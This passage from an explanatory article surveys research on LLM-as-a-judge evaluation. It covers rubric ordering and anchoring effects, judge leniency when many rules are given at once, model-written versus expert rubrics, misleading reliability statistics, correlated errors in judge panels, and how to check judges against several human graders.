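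That may also be why newer judges have barely improved on MT-Bench. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa doubled on JudgeBench, where each pair has a correct answer, but rose only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. A more capable judge can get more of the facts and mathematics right, but it still can't agree with both of two people who prefer different answers. Reasoning depth probably falls between these cases, since a judge can be wrong about whether an answer tests a rival cause, but even a more capable one can't determine whether the rubric's author meant depth in Ruth's sense or Omar's.

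### Changing the form of the rubric

A judge that grades answers one at a time can't favour the first of two answers, but its rubric still lists the score levels in some order. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed that order, replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals, and attached a sample answer with a score. They tested GPT-4o (May 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), Mistral Small (January 2025), and Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B (April 2025).

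Reordering or relabelling the levels hardly affected GPT-4o, whose correlations with the reference scores moved by about 0.03 at most. Qwen3-8B was more sensitive. When the levels appeared in random order, its correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.51 on one set of 320 answers, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 on the two larger sets. Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 slightly improved GPT-4o's agreement with human scores on the two sets that had them.

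The sample answers had the largest effect. When the instructions included a sample with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to the sample's. They didn't do this when the sample had the top score. Correlations with human scores were generally highest with samples that scored 4 or 5.

Showing a judge a single answer marked 3 to teach it what "some depth" means may lead it to start giving 3s. A balanced set with one sample for each level might avoid the problem, but Li and colleagues attached only one sample at a time. Their main measure, correlation, doesn't show whether a judge has become harsher or more lenient, so a team should compare average scores before and after editing a prompt.

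### One rule at a time or all at once

Sending a judge the whole rubric in one request is cheaper than sending each criterion separately, but it can change how the judge interprets individual criteria. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), using 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The judges were GPT-OSS-120B and Olmo-3-32B from 2025, and Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 from 2026.

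In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant says it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules, including that one.

This was typical. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and for almost all of these rules the judge was more lenient with the full set. The judges' verdicts on individual rules had changed, not how they combined them. When they had to list a verdict for each rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the list.

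Liao and colleagues also counted how often the verdict on a whole set of rules contradicted the separate verdicts on each rule. This happened in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase is expected from the number of rules alone, because a single violation breaks the whole set. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of replies that break no rules under each rule, it would flag 2% of them under at least one of two rules, but 44% under at least one of 57. The changes in verdicts on individual rules are therefore better evidence that context affects verdicts.

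Those changes don't show which verdict was right. Some of the largest were for rules such as "Be warm" and "Be creative", and a judge considering only warmth may be too strict. Other changes are harder to explain that way. In one example from Liao and colleagues' project page, an assistant told a user that their family would be better off if the user died. Olmo-3-32B marked the reply as a violation when given only the rule against encouraging self-harm, but accepted it when given all 57 rules.

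Telling judges to work through the rules one by one made three of them more consistent but two, Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5, less consistent. Training worked better, cutting Gemma's rate of contradiction from 71% to 38% on new conversations. But the training rewarded Gemma for matching its own verdicts on separate rules, so it would also have reinforced any mistakes in those verdicts. In another test, an automated process rewrote the rules to specify which ones took priority and where exceptions applied. The two best rewrites removed the contradiction in 18% and 21% of conversations and introduced one in 4%.

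A depth checklist with four to nine criteria is closer to the two-rule case than to the 57-rule one. It also adds up points, a method Liao and colleagues didn't test. Still, a team can easily check for this problem by scoring a sample of answers both ways. If the totals differ, people should read the answers that got different scores before the team decides which method to trust.

### Whose reading the judge applies

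Even a judge that gave the same verdict in every order and format would have to interpret "depth". Having models write the rubric is one way to find out how they interpret such words. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B) to write rubrics for chatbot replies, news summaries and biomedical summaries. In their method, GER-Eval, the models then score texts with the resulting rubrics.

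Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", which it applies consistently but other models don't share. Their evidence for the consistency is thin. They measured it by checking whether a model gave the same scores with and without worked examples. Averaged over all the models and datasets, models did so 69% of the time with their own rubrics and 71% with rubrics that people had written, so they were no more consistent with their own.

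Agreement between models depended heavily on the material. When all five models scored replies in casual conversation with GPT-4o's rubric, the intraclass correlation for "Depth" was 0.78, the highest of the rubric's seven dimensions. When they scored biomedical summaries with Llama's rubric, the correlation for "Depth" was 0.13, and no dimension exceeded 0.19. The rubrics came from different models, though, and the summaries may have varied less in quality, which would lower the coefficient. Still, a team can't assume that judges who agree about depth in casual conversation will also agree about it in medicine.

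*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people. Experts wrote yes/no criteria for each task without seeing the responses to it. Seven judges then chose the better response in each of 1,147 pairs. The judges ranged from GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) to models released between November 2025 and early 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus.

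The judges' choices matched people's preferences 47 to 60% of the time when the judges used criteria they had written themselves, and 73 to 85% of the time when they used the experts' criteria. The gain averaged 26 percentage points and was almost as large for the newest judges as for the oldest. Having models generate more criteria or revise them repeatedly didn't close the gap.

In one example of what the models' rubrics missed, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The experts' rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% and calculates an answer scores higher. A judge could apply the model's rubric accurately and give the same score every time, and still reward a response for making up the interest rate.

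The 26 points overstate the likely gap on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead a judge, or in which the reasoning contained errors. Two of the judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The test also treats people's preferences as correct, so it measures how well a rubric helps a judge reproduce those preferences, which aren't always right. That measure is still useful when people will read the answers.

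Even with a good rubric, some judges noted that a response failed an essential requirement and then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. A team can prevent this by having the judge mark each criterion and a program calculate the result.

### A reliable-looking judge that is too lenient

Reliability statistics can also make a lenient judge look as good as a perfect one. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) marked short science answers against ten-item checklists. The answers were artificial, so the correct mark for every item was known in advance. The paper calculates KR-20 for the 180 answers with usable marks. This coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others.

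The judge credited 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. With a pass mark of six out of ten, it made the wrong decision for one answer in ten. These errors left the reliability coefficient, KR-20, almost the same: 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones.

KR-20 couldn't show this because it depends mainly on how much the answers vary. In simulations with the same error rate, it rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. A developer who saw 0.52 and dismissed the judge as unreliable would also have been misled.

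Many of the missing items had been replaced by a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim. A judge using a depth checklist could easily make the same mistake. If the clinic answer includes a remark that patients' habits change over time, a lenient judge may count this as naming a rival explanation. Calculating the two error rates for each item shows which items are prone to this mistake. In the science test, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few items might have prevented many of the errors.

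### What a panel of judges can fix

Because repeated runs of one judge repeat its biases, many teams use several models and take an average or a majority vote. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. If their mistakes coincide, extra judges add little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures the overlap with the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ between the errors of two judges, and estimates how many independent judges a panel of $k$ is worth:

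$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

For its nine judges, $\bar{\phi}$ was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/4.13 = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same overlap would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent votes can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would be less than one. If the nine gave the same wrong answer each time, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were mistaken. A team that has people review only the items on which the judges disagree would miss those mistakes.

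Shared training is one plausible reason model judges make the same errors. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and often on similar human ratings, so several models may learn to favour confident, well-organised prose. But errors can also coincide among judges with nothing in common, because some items are hard for any scorer or because the reference answer is wrong.

A panel's majority vote can also agree with humans slightly less than its best member does. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models judge replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for their majority vote. The panel still has some value, because the team couldn't have known that Gemini was the best judge without human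 scores.

Panels therefore work well against random errors and one model's peculiar preferences. In Messing's study, for example, averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with human votes. But panels can't correct a preference that all their members share. If every judge takes depth to mean a long chain of steps, the panel will agree with Ruth, and the scores won't reflect Omar's objection. Choosing judges whose errors overlap least should help more than adding judges, but measuring the overlap requires answers that people have already scored.

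### Checking a judge against people

A team should check each dimension separately, since a judge can be excellent on one and poor on another. In the psychosis study, the panel's overall kappa was 0.74, but kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether a reply embellished the user's beliefs, to 0.97, for whether it failed to refer the user to help.

Each answer also needs scores from several people, because the result can change greatly depending on which human scores the judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Matching at least one expert becomes easier as the experts disagree more.

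A common claim for a judge is that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. These made-up kappas show how a judge could pass that test by taking sides:

| Pair | Correctness | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Judge and Ruth | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Judge and Omar | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The judge can replace either person for scoring correctness, but its depth scores follow only Ruth's reading. Its average kappa with people on depth is 0.45, three times the kappa between Ruth and Omar, so a summary could truthfully report that it agrees with people better than they agree with each other. The team would see that the judge follows Ruth if it reported the judge's agreement with each person separately.

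*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, checks its model judge with several statistics because each can reveal a fault that the others miss. Alongside correlation, it reports the average size of the judge's errors, which reveals a consistently strict judge, and kappa at the pass mark, which shows whether the errors change who passes. Jiang and colleagues are similarly cautious about a medical benchmark whose judge correlates strongly with clinicians, since correlation doesn't measure agreement beyond chance.

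*BenGER* also reports the reliability of one human grader and of the graders' average. The reliability of the average limits how closely a judge's scores can correlate with it. If one person's scores have a reliability of 0.50, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75. A judge that measured the graders' shared standard perfectly would then correlate with their average at √0.75 = 0.87, while a fourth person would be expected to reach only √(0.50 × 0.75) = 0.61. A judge that reaches 0.70 is therefore doing better than another human grader would, even though its correlation is well below 1.

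*BenGER* uses the alt-test as its main criterion for whether a judge can replace a human grader. The test leaves out one grader at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining graders at least as well as the omitted grader does. The comparison is fair, but it favours the majority. If two graders read depth as Ruth does and one reads it as Omar does, a judge that copies Ruth will do well.

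Before anyone uses a judge, Norman and colleagues recommend reporting a chance-corrected coefficient, swapping the order of answers, repeating the scoring at least three times, and testing on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. They also advise making the corrected coefficient the headline figure, but lopsided data need an exception because of the kappa paradox, which is why *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* omits kappa. For such data, the judge's two error rates on each criterion are more useful, as long as the sample contains enough failures. If only ten of 100 answers fail to name a rival cause, a judge that wrongly credits a tenth of such answers will make about one such mistake, which is too few to estimate that error rate reliably.

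For depth, the team should compare the judge's scores with those of several people who apply the definition the team has chosen. If the team scores Ruth's and Omar's standards separately, it needs a separate prompt for each and should check each set of scores against people who share that reading.
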